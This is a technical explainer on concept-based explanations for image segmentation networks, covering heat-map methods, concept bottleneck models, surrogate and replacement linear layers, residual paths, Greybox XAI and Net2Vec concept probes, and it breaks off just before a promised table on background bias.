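# Explaining image segmentation networks with linear layers over named concepts

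## Segmentation networks, concepts and linear layers

Image segmentation assigns a class label, such as "road", "sky" or "tumour", to every pixel of an image. A segmentation network is a neural network that does this. Engineers build them for automated driving, and medical researchers build them to outline organs and lesions. The network doesn't explain the labels it assigns. One way to explain them uses concepts, which are properties or parts that people can name and recognise in an image, such as "wheel", "striped texture" or "irregular border". An analyst scores a fixed list of concepts in each part of the image, fits a linear layer (a weighted sum) from those scores to the labels, and interprets the weights as the importance of each concept for each class.

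Most of the evidence behind this procedure comes from image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on models that predict through named concepts, describes image classification as the predominant use of such models. Classifiers and segmentation networks share many components, so a finding about a classifier is a reason to expect the same of a segmentation network, but it isn't proof.

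### From image to mask

Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024), in *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network in medical imaging, on scans of patients with brain tumours. The network's input is one 192-by-192-pixel slice of the brain, imaged with four different scanner settings. The four images are its input channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a photograph.

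The first half of the network, the encoder, passes the slice through layers of small filters that respond to local patterns, and shrinks the grid as it goes. Its output is a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image and its surroundings. Training determines what these numbers mean, but they have no names. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the coarse grid back to the size of the image. In a U-Net, extra connections carry fine detail straight from the encoder to the decoder, since the shrinking would otherwise blur the borders.

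The network outputs one logit per class at each pixel, which is the class's score before it is converted into a probability. Torda and colleagues used four classes (background, dead or non-enhancing tumour core, swelling around the tumour, and enhancing tumour), so a slice yields 192 × 192 × 4 = 147,456 logits. The softmax function converts the four logits at a pixel into four probabilities that add up to one. For instance, logits of 0.5, 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.09, 0.57 and 0.21, and the pixel is labelled as swelling because the third probability is the highest. The pixels with the same label form that class's mask.

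Researchers usually compare two masks by their intersection over union (IoU), the area where the masks overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a radiologist marks 10 pixels as tumour, the network marks 8, and 6 pixels appear in both masks. Together the masks cover 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 pixels, so the IoU is 6/12, or 0.5. Medical papers often give the Dice coefficient instead, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. In this example it is 12/18, or 0.67, which makes the same errors look milder. Neither measure shows whether the errors lie along the border of the tumour or in a separate false patch. Both work for any pair of masks, including the network's own mask and the mask from a linear layer that imitates it.

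### What heat maps leave out

The usual explanation of an image network is a heat map, a colouring of the image that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted the best-known method for classifiers, Grad-CAM, to segmentation and named the result Seg-Grad-CAM. The user picks a layer of the network, a class c and a set M of pixels to explain. The method adds up the logits of class c over M and computes the gradient of that sum, meaning how much the sum would change if each number in the chosen layer changed slightly. It then averages the gradients within each channel k of the layer to get one weight per channel, and adds up the channels with those weights:

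$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^k_c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^k_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Here $A^k$ is the grid of values in channel k, N is the number of positions in that grid, $y^c_{ij}$ is the logit of class c at pixel (i, j), and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

On street scenes, Vinogradova and colleagues noticed that the maps looked more like the predicted mask as they moved the chosen layer from the end of the encoder towards the output. They learned more from the maps at the end of the encoder. One such map for the class "sky" was brightest on a tree, and they suggested that the tree may help the network to predict sky. But the map does not show whether the network responded to the texture of the leaves, the dark outline or the height of the tree in the picture.

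Seg-Grad-CAM has a second weakness, which Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau pointed out in *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023): it gives each channel the same weight at every position. If M is a small region in the bottom right corner, a channel's values in the top left corner still enter the map with that weight, though that corner probably had no effect on the region. Seg-XRes-CAM multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the channels, with an option to pool the gradients over small windows. Pooling over the whole grid is equivalent to Seg-Grad-CAM. The evidence for the improvement was visual. On sample images, the new maps agreed better than the old ones with maps from RISE, which covers parts of the image with random masks and records how the prediction changes. Hasany and colleagues found their maps too fine to be a sufficient explanation, and left the choice of layer to the user.

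Better-placed heat maps still resemble the mask. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, observed that heat maps for segmentation often look like the prediction and add little when they do. Torda and colleagues called them "fundamentally redundant once the segmentation map is known". That seems fair when the network uses no context, but it is too strong when the network relies on context. Dreyer and colleagues show a horse whose segmentation depended partly on the hurdle next to it, and a heat map that lights up outside the mask gives a reviewer something to investigate.

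These methods remain in use. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the last layer of the decoder, with the predicted mask as the region to explain. Vinogradova and colleagues saw the maps become copies of the mask at around that layer. According to Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, neither of the two segmentation methods had been tested causally when it appeared. Their benchmark blanks out the fifth of the target region that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence in that region falls. Maps made by masking patches of the image and measuring the change in output identified the pixels that mattered better than either gradient method, although the Seg-XRes-CAM type of map was faster and more stable.

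Even a map that passes such a test gives only locations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps from a classifier for the same photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". People also have trouble inferring content from location. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment on classifiers in which participants used heat maps to judge whether the picture or a caption printed on it mattered more to the network's prediction. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

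### Concepts and the linear layer

A concept-based explanation names what the network detected. In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a classifier labelled an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A heat map could have highlighted the animal's coat, but a reader would still have had to guess that the spots caused the error.

According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition of a "concept" is any notion that natural language can describe. This includes objects, parts, materials, colours and properties of a whole scene, such as "sunny". A concept need not be a class that the network predicts. The analyst fixes the list of concepts, called the vocabulary, before building the explanation. Some methods instead search the network's features for recurring patterns,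 which a person then names, though some of these patterns may have no name.

A concept score measures how strongly a concept is detected in an image, region or pixel. It can come from a concept vector, which is a direction in the network's feature space that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. A concept map consists of one concept's scores at every position in an image.

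The linear layer turns scores into logits. For class k at pixel p,

$$\mathrm{logit}_k(p) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j(p) + b_k$$

where $c_j(p)$ is the score of concept j at pixel p, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects concept j to class k, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias, the logit that class k receives when every concept score is zero. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The product $w_{kj}\,c_j(p)$ is the contribution of concept j to class k at that pixel. For regions the formula stays the same, with p standing for a region.

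In an invented example, the vocabulary has two concepts, "lane marking" and "kerb", which score 0.8 and 0.3 at one pixel. If the class "road" has weights 2.5 and −1.0 and a bias of 0.2, its logit is 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9. If "pavement" has weights −1.5 and 2.0 and a bias of 0.4, its logit is −1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The pixel is labelled road because of the lane-marking score, which adds 2.0 to the road logit and subtracts 1.2 from the pavement logit. Only the concept scores change from pixel to pixel, so one small table of weights describes the layer's behaviour on every image.

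Because the layer adds each concept's contribution independently, it cannot express that a dark patch matters only where the border is irregular, unless the vocabulary includes that combination as a separate concept. Most interpretability work still maps concepts to outputs with a simple linear model, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). Neural additive models are among the exceptions. They pass each concept score through its own small network before adding the results.

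*CFM* (2026) already uses a closely related formula for segmentation, splitting the decision at each pixel into contributions from individual concepts. Each concept's weight is the similarity between its vector and the text of the predicted label, whereas the procedure described here fits the weights to data.

### Concept bottleneck models

Predicting through named concepts goes back at least to 2009, in work on faces and animals. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the approach its present name and form. The model computes f(g(x)), where a network g turns the image x into concept scores and a second function f turns those scores into the prediction. The scores are called a "bottleneck" because f receives no other information about the image.

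Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks other than segmentation. For bird photographs, the model predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer used them to choose among 200 species. For knee x-rays, it predicted 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and graded the severity of arthritis from them. In the x-ray model f was a small three-layer network, so that result is not evidence about linear layers. They trained f on the true concept labels, on the scores that g had learned to produce, or together with g in one run. On birds, joint training gave an error of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network without a bottleneck. On x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

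One caveat to the bird result is that Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy attribute labels with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows got that label. Each species therefore had one fixed list of attributes in training. Such a list suits a linear layer better than the scores of a single pixel, where half the object may be out of view.

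Koh and colleagues stressed that users can correct the concept scores in such a model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct that score, and the prediction changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same concepts from the features of ordinary networks that had never trained on them. For birds, the average concept error was about 9%, against about 3% in the bottleneck models. Explaining an existing segmentation network involves the same disadvantage, because it also learned its features without training on the named concepts.

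### Grey boxes, fidelity and faithfulness

Most of a bottleneck model is still opaque even when its last step is linear. The reader can check how "lane marking" affects "road" but not how the network arrived at 0.8 for "lane marking". A model like this, which joins an opaque network to a transparent model so that a person can read only the last step, is called a grey-box model. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, built one for image classification by feeding the output of an encoder-decoder into a logistic regression over object parts. *An Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Using Two Different Strategies for Amended Self-Labeling* (Grau, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) uses "grey box" differently, to mean a transparent model that learns from the predictions of an already trained black box and then makes the final predictions by itself.

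Fidelity and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely the linear layer's output agrees with the network's output. Faithfulness is whether the explanation names what the network's output actually depends on.

Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness because it needs only the outputs of the black box and its explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes the standard practice, which is to compute an ordinary accuracy score with the black box's answers in place of the true labels. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful, and Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may use age and criminal history but not race. Since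 all three are correlated in the data, a model that includes race can match the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS computes them. Concepts in images are also correlated. Lane markings lie on roads, and roads lie in the lower part of most street photographs, so a layer that gives "lane marking" a large weight could reproduce the road mask of a network that relies mainly on position.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, that some authors write "fidelity" where others write "faithfulness". They separate both from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would need no explanation. They also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable and ask for degrees of it, measured for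 a particular model and kind of input. By their account, transparent designs must be tested too, so a linear layer whose weights can all be inspected needs the same tests as a heat map before anyone treats those weights as facts about the network.

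## Deciding what the linear layer stands for

The weights of a linear layer describe whatever output the analyst fitted it to reproduce, which may not be the network's output. Two analysts with the same segmentation network, vocabulary and concept scores can get different weights if one fits the layer to the network's masks and the other fits it to masks that people drew. Only the first analyst's weights describe the network's behaviour.

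Four arrangements cover the methods in this section:

- A surrogate imitates the network. The whole network stays frozen, and the analyst fits the linear layer to the network's own output.
- A replacement takes over from the network's last layers. The earlier layers stay frozen, the analyst fits the linear layer to the true labels, and the new model makes the predictions from then on.
- A replacement with a residual path has a second route from the features to the output, which bypasses the concepts and which nobody reads.
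- A part-map classifier gets its concepts from a segmentation network. The network marks the parts of an object, and the linear layer uses the list of parts to label the whole image.

For the surrogate and the replacement, the difference comes down to one symbol:

$$\text{surrogate: } \min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(Wc(x)+b,\;F(x)\big) \qquad\quad \text{replacement: } \min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(Wc(x)+b,\;y\big)$$

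Here c(x) holds the concept scores for an image, region or pixel x, W and b are the weights and biases, F(x) is the network's output, and y is the true label. The loss ℓ measures the error, and the analyst minimizes its average over the data.

Whether the analyst fits the linear layer to the network's labels or to the true labels matters wherever the network is wrong. Suppose the only concept in the vocabulary is "shadow", which is either present or absent, and half of the pixels are road, both in shadow and in light. The network labels every pixel in the light correctly but labels 90% of the shaded pixels as road. The analyst fits a logistic regression, which is a linear layer whose logits become probabilities. If it is a surrogate, fitted to the network's labels, "shadow" gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for road. If it is a replacement, fitted to the true labels, the weight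 is zero. A reviewer would therefore see the effect of the network's errors in shadow only in the surrogate.

The experiments below all used models that label whole images. They show how the arrangements behave, but the numbers may not carry over to masks.

### Surrogates

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) builds surrogates by concept-based model extraction. The method starts with a trained classifier and a small set of images with concept labels. For each concept, it trains a small predictor on each layer's features and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. It then runs the chosen predictors over all the training images and fits a logistic regression or a decision tree to the network's labels for those images.

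Their first test used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes, where they knew which concepts the networks needed. One network had to recognise shape and the other the combination of shape and size, and both classified every image correctly. The surrogates agreed with them on 100% and 99.3% of the test images, respectively. The second test used the bird photographs and 112 attributes from Koh's study. The network identified 82.7% of the birds correctly, and the surrogate agreed with it on only 74.4% of the images.

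Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the bird network relied on information outside the vocabulary. A concept bottleneck model, which learned the attributes directly and used only them to identify the birds, reached 75.7% accuracy. They argued that the attributes a network can learn from these photographs therefore don't account for the bird network's 82.7%. That is plausible, but 75.7% is not a firm upper limit. The jointly trained bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues got about 80% of the birds right, although joint training also gives a network more freedom to put other information into the attribute scores.

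Poor concept scores can also lower the agreement. When Kazhdan and colleagues used Net2Vec, an older way of scoring concepts, on the same network for the shape task, the agreement dropped from 100% to 24.5%. An analyst who had only the Net2Vec scores might have decided that the network did not use shape, even though shape was all it needed. On the bird photographs, a quarter of the test images had at least four wrongly predicted attributes. With the true attributes, a logistic regression identified 96.4% of the birds, but much of that accuracy came from the majority vote that had given each species a single list of attributes.

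In the bird results, the bottleneck model agreed with the network on 77.5% of the images, more often than the surrogate did, even though it was not trained to imitate the network. Two models that are both usually right will usually agree, so a surrogate's agreement is most informative on the images that the network gets wrong.

A more recent surrogate covers only part of the network's behaviour. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents CBM-HNMU, a method that first finds the classes a network tends to confuse. For one network trained on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it found seven such classes, including sword lily and bougainvillea. A language model writes the vocabulary of concepts. To score these concepts, the method extracts recurring visual patterns from a hidden layer of the network and compares them with the concepts using CLIP, a separate model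 trained to match images with text. The linear layer then learns to reproduce the network's logits for the confused classes.

The restriction to a few classes seems to be necessary. The surrogate's error in imitating the original model stayed fairly stable while the chosen classes made up less than a quarter of the dataset, but grew considerably when it had to cover every class. Xiong and colleagues plot this error on a normalised scale, which shows the trend but not how close the imitation is in absolute terms. For a segmentation network, this suggests fitting a surrogate to a few classes, such as "road" and "pavement", before attempting all the classes of a street scene.

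CBM-HNMU then changes the network. It zeroes the surrogate's weights for concepts that pushed it towards wrong answers, and trains the network to match the edited surrogate on the confused classes. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, and the largest gain was from 80.92% to 83.56%. When Xiong and colleagues removed concepts at random, accuracy still rose in all six comparisons, by roughly two fifths as much as with the chosen concepts, so the extra training probably helped by itself. Retraining also changes the network's parameters, so an explanation of the original network no longer applies to the new one.

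Without such retraining, a surrogate leaves the network unchanged. If a user changes the score for "lane marking" from 0.8 to 0, only the surrogate's answer changes. Koh and colleagues saw this as an important limitation of explaining a network after training. Even if an analyst finds a combination of features that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter those features so that only that concept changes in the network.

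### Replacements

In a replacement, correcting a concept score changes the prediction, because the linear layer is part of the model that makes it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built replacements from classifiers that were already trained. They froze the network up to its last layer, then fitted a vector for each concept to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, and froze these vectors too. The images could come from a different dataset. They then trained only a linear layer to predict the true labels from the concept scores, with a penalty that favours few and small weights.

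The table gives their results for the original classifier, the replacement, and the replacement with a residual path. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, and mean average precision measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. Higher is better throughout.

| Dataset and task | Measure | Original | Replacement | With residual path |
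|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, 20 objects in everyday scenes | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions from another source | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

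COCO-Stuff has labels for every pixel, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it only to recognise which objects were in a picture.

They described the replacement as comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and AUROC fell by 0.085 on ISIC.

A later replication study, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generally reproduced the claims that the method preserves performance and that it doesn't need a dataset with concept labels.

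For malignant lesions, the largest weights belonged to "blue-whitish veil", "atypical pigment network" and "irregular streaks", which dermatologists also associate with malignancy. But a layer fitted to true diagnoses should give these signs large weights whatever the original classifier did. The match supports the new model, but it isn't evidence that the original classifier used those signs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect even within the new model.

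A replacement does give people a model they can edit. In one experiment, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures had tables without dogs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Over ten scenarios of this kind, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0%, nearly half of the gain from retraining on pictures like those in the test. But the replication study did not reproduce the claim about editing, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

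Newer replacements lose much less accuracy. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from the features that CLIP computes for an image and rewrite them as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, plus a remainder:

$$I = \sum_j s_j v_j + \epsilon$$

Here I is the feature vector of the image, $v_j$ is the vector of concept j, $s_j$ is its score and ε is the remainder. PCBM-ReD discards ε and fits a linear layer to the sum $\sum_j s_j v_j$. If $u_k$ is the layer's vector for class k, the logit is $\sum_j s_j\,(u_k \cdot v_j)$ plus a bias, so the weight of concept j is $u_k \cdot v_j$. Over 11 classification tasks, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear layer on the full features. On CIFAR-100, with a smaller version of CLIP, it reached 70.0%, compared with 56.0% for the 2022 method.

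Gong and colleagues achieved this partly by choosing the vocabulary to suit the features. An algorithm finds recurring patterns in the features, language models name and grade the patterns, and a selection step keeps the concepts that best reconstruct the features. An analyst who has to use a fixed clinical vocabulary may not get the same result. High accuracy also doesn't confirm that the names are right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that even random, meaningless "concepts" can give competitive accuracy.

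### Replacements with a residual path

When the vocabulary is too poor for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that works directly on the features. They first fit the concept weights and freeze them, then train the second predictor to supply what is missing:

$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(Wc(x)+b+r(f(x)),\;y\big)$$

Here f(x) is the frozen feature vector and r is the residual predictor, a linear layer. In the table above, adding r raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original 70.1%.

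The recovery says little about the concepts. In this method each concept score is a weighted sum of the features, so c(x) = Vf(x), where each row of V comes from one concept vector. If R is the weight matrix of the residual predictor, the two paths add up to

$$WVf(x) + Rf(x) = (WV + R)\,f(x)$$

apart from the biases. This is an ordinary linear layer on the features. Whatever the concept weights W are, some R turns the total into any linear layer one likes, including the original one. On both CIFAR datasets, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original" was exactly such a layer. A vocabulary of irrelevant words could have reached the same accuracy with the help of the residual path.

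The concept weights are frozen before the residual predictor is trained, so they are identical in the two versions of the model, but they don't mean the same thing in both. For example, the residual path may subtract most of the effect of a weight of 2.0 on "lane marking". Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that in their models the residual path mainly corrected wrong predictions, and they warn that it may dominate when the vocabulary is insufficient.

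Another version joins the concept scores and the features into one list and fits a single layer to it. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), this preserves performance but reduces faithfulness to the bottleneck. It also makes the concept weights harder to interpret than fitting in sequence does, because the layer can shift weight between a concept and the features that encode it.

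Evidence on whether people can still steer such a model is mixed. In the experiment with tables and dogs, editing raised accuracy by only 5.8 points with the residual path, compared with 9.3 without it, presumably because the path still carried information about dogs. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were nearly equal, at 9.4 and 9.9 points. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested correcting individual concept scores on datasets where plain replacements had responded poorly. A residual path improved the predictions slightly but did not significantly change how fast they improved as users corrected more concepts.

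To measure how much of the decision bypasses the named concepts, an analyst can produce the segmentation mask with and without the residual path and compute the IoU of the two masks. If the IoU is low, the concept weights explain only a fraction of the decision.

### Part-map classifiers: Greybox XAI

Greybox XAI, the method of Bennetot and colleagues, takes its concepts from a segmentation network's final output, whereas the three arrangements so far take them from inside a network. Its main test was on MonuMAI, a dataset of about 1,500 photographs of façades in four architectural styles, with boxes drawn around 15 kinds of feature, such as horseshoe arches and pointed arches.

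The method trains two models separately. DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, learns to mark the architectural features in a photograph. The dataset has boxes instead of exact outlines, so the network learns to draw squarish patches. A logistic regression learns to predict the style from a list of ones and zeros showing which features the annotators found. Bennetot and colleagues then freeze both models and connect them. For a new photograph, the segmentation network produces a map of the features, a simple procedure lists every feature that appears in the map with enough confidence, and the logistic regression predicts the style from that list.

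The logistic regression predicted the right style 97.65% of the time from the annotators' lists. The complete system, which uses lists from the segmentation network, was right 94.04% of the time, so errors in the part maps lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points. The table compares the complete system with other models, including DeepLabv3+ adapted to predict the style directly. PASCAL-Part is a second dataset with more classes and more parts.

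| Model | MonuMAI accuracy (%) | PASCAL-Part accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greybox XAI | 94.04 | 88.30 |
| DeepLabv3+ as a direct classifier | 96.02 | 90.18 |
| ResNet101, a convolutional classifier | 95.69 | 90.12 |
| DeiT-B, a transformer classifier | 96.48 | 90.85 |
| EXPLANet, an earlier part-based model | 90.40 | 82.4 |

The fairest comparison is with the adapted DeepLabv3+, which shares most of its design with the segmentation network in Greybox XAI. Classifying from named parts lowered the score by about two points on each dataset. Fixed rules from expert knowledge, with no training, scored only 54.79% on MonuMAI, so fitting the weights helped.

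Those weights are also flawed because they favour Baroque on features that occur in both Baroque and Renaissance buildings. Rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes have weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10 for Baroque, but 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 for Renaissance. A façade with only these three features therefore scores 0.30 for Baroque and 0.06 for Renaissance, and the system classifies it as Baroque when it could equally be Renaissance.

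Bennetot and colleagues compared the signs of the weights with an art historians' diagram that links features to styles, and found a perfect match. They concluded that the explanations are valid as long as the segmentation is correct. But the comparison was lenient because it counted any positive weight as a link. Rounded arches therefore matched the diagram for both styles, even though their weights for the two styles differ by a factor of 13.

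The list of parts discards position, size and number. One pixel of a pointed arch counts as much as 3,000 pixels, which makes the system tolerant of some mistakes. In one example, the network missed several copies of a feature, but the predicted style was still right because one copy was enough. In another, the network marked features that weren't there, and the logistic regression predicted the wrong style with a confident-looking explanation.

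The weights contain no information about the segmentation network, which is the main limitation for anyone who wants to explain that network. The logistic regression learned from the annotators' lists, so replacing DeepLabv3+ with a different network would not change any weight. Bennetot and colleagues say that their framework can't explain segmentation. It explains why a façade with a pointed arch is classified as Gothic, but not why the network detected a pointed arch.

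### Applying the arrangements to masks

A linear layer meant as a surrogate for a segmentation network is fitted to the network's logit or label at each pixel, including its mistakes, while a layer meant to replace the network is fitted to the annotators' masks. The two targets are easy to confuse in practice because datasets come with the annotators' masks, and running the network and storing its output takes an extra step. An analyst who fits the layer to the annotators' masks has built a new segmentation model, even if every concept score came from the old network's features.

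If a concept layer replaces part of the network, we must also choose which part. Segmentation networks commonly end in a linear layer that works on each pixel separately, and a concept layer can replace it while leaving the encoder and decoder intact. If the concept layer is placed right after the encoder of a U-Net, it replaces the whole decoder, along with the skip connections that carry fine detail. The predicted borders will be less accurate, and the weights will describe a model that is very different from the original.

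The weights in CFM, the segmentation method mentioned earlier, reflect what its text representation associates with a class name. They are not fitted to any target, so CFM matches none of these descriptions exactly.

The choice of arrangement follows from the question:

| Question | Arrangement | Target for the linear layer | What the weights describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this network label these pixels as road, including where it is wrong? | Surrogate | The network's logits or labels | How the network's output varies with the concept scores |
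| Why does it confuse road with pavement? | Surrogate for those two classes | The network's logits for the two classes | The same, for those classes only |
| Can we use a segmentation model whose last step people can read and correct? | Replacement | True masks | The last step of the new model |
| Can we keep the accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete? | Replacement with a residual path | True masks, for the concept weights and then for the residual path | The readable share of the new model's decision |
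| Given the parts that the network found, why does the whole image get this label? | Part-map classifier | True image labels | The link between parts and image labels |
| Why did the network mark this part here? | Surrogate, with the part as the class | The network's logits for that part | How the part's logit varies with the concept scores |

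## Scoring the concepts in each part of an image

The linear layer takes only the concept scores as input. If the map labelled "lane marking" actually detects grey asphalt, the weight listed for lane markings is a weight for asphalt, and readers can't detect the error from the table of weights.

Scores can come from the features of the network under study, from a separate network that segments parts, or from a vision-language model such as CLIP. Only scores computed from the features contain information about the network, because the other models describe the image and give the same scores whichever network the analyst wants to explain. Those scores can still be used in a surrogate, where the linear layer shows how the network's labels vary with the image's contents. But correlated concepts can then mislead the reader, as race did in the COMPAS example.

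| Source of the scores | What the analyst supplies | Computed from the network's features? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on masks | Outlines of the concept in a few dozen images | Yes |
| Probe trained on example images | Images with and without the concept | Yes |
| Separate part segmenter | Outlines of every part in a full training set | No |
| CLIP | A word or phrase | No |
| Layer trained to imitate CLIP | A word or phrase, and unlabelled images | Yes, but CLIP defines the concept |

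### Choosing the vocabulary

Analysts usually draw up a vocabulary either by asking a language model what each class looks like or by taking the parts and attributes that annotators have marked in an existing dataset (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*).

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, used the first way for image classifiers. They asked GPT for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then discarded phrases that were too long, too close to a class name or to another phrase, or absent from the training images. This left 370 concepts for 200 bird species and 4,741 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A shorter list would suit a reviewer better, because inspecting 4,741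 concept maps one by one is impractical.

The question about surroundings is useful for segmentation because a network may rely on water to find boats. If "water" is missing from the vocabulary, its effect can end up in the weight of another concept that occurs near water. Removing near-copies of the class names also matters, because a layer that explains "road" by "road surface" will fit well but give the reader no useful information.

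A concept also has to be large and frequent enough to score. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) kept only objects that appeared in at least 150 images of their dataset and covered at least 1% of the image area, which left 148 objects. On a coarse map of 7 × 7 positions, each cell covers about 2% of the image, so an object at the 1% limit fills about half a cell. Some concepts, such as greyscale, describe the whole image and have no outline, so they can only have one score per image, repeated at every pixel.

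### Probes trained on masks

Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, turns concept scoring into a small segmentation task. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network and collect images with a mask of the concept.
2. Run the images through the frozen network and store the layer's feature map, with C numbers at each grid position.
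3. Bring the feature maps and the masks to a common size.
4. Fit one vector of C weights, the same at every position, so that the score is near 1 inside the mask and near 0 outside it.
5. Apply the vector to the feature map of a new image and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The score of concept j at position p is

$$c_j(p) = \sigma\big(v_j \cdot f(p) + b_j\big)$$

where f(p) is the list of features at that position, $v_j$ is the concept vector, $b_j$ is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To take an invented case with two features, let f(p) be (2.0, 0.5), the vector (1.5, −1.0) and the constant −1. The sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82.

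The fit minimises a weighted error over all positions of the training images:

$$-\sum_p \Big[\alpha\, m(p)\log c_j(p) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-m(p))\log\big(1-c_j(p)\big)\Big]$$

Here m(p) is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The factor α gives extra weight to positions inside the mask when the concept is small, since otherwise a score of zero everywhere would look like a good fit.

Schwalbe and colleagues explain that the probe has to be simple because a powerful enough one could find wheels even in the output of a network that merely copied its input, since the image already contains everything needed to find them. A linear probe succeeds only if the features already separate wheels from everything else. A simple probe also needs fewer labeled images. Each image supplies at least 256 grid positions, and the vector seldom has more than about 500 weights, so 50 images per concept were enough for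 their experiments.

The resulting maps are rough. Averaged over more than 50 concepts and seven networks, their IoU with the true masks was 0.23 at an early layer, 0.38 at a middle layer and 0.45 at a late layer. A variant that fits one vector per image and then averages the vectors scored slightly higher, at 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48. All the concepts were whole objects, which networks tend to represent in late layers. Colours and textures are often easier to find in early layers, so "lane marking" and "pedestrian" may need different layers.

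### Background bias

A probe learns from everything that differs between the inside and the outside of its masks. If all the boats in the training images are on water, the vector may partly depend on water. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes from ten groups, such as fields, roads and indoor rooms. They used 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another, with five image classifiers and two object detectors, but no segmentation networks.

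The table shows the change in IoU of Net2Vec probes on some of these backgrounds, as a percentage of their IoU on arbitrary backgrounds.

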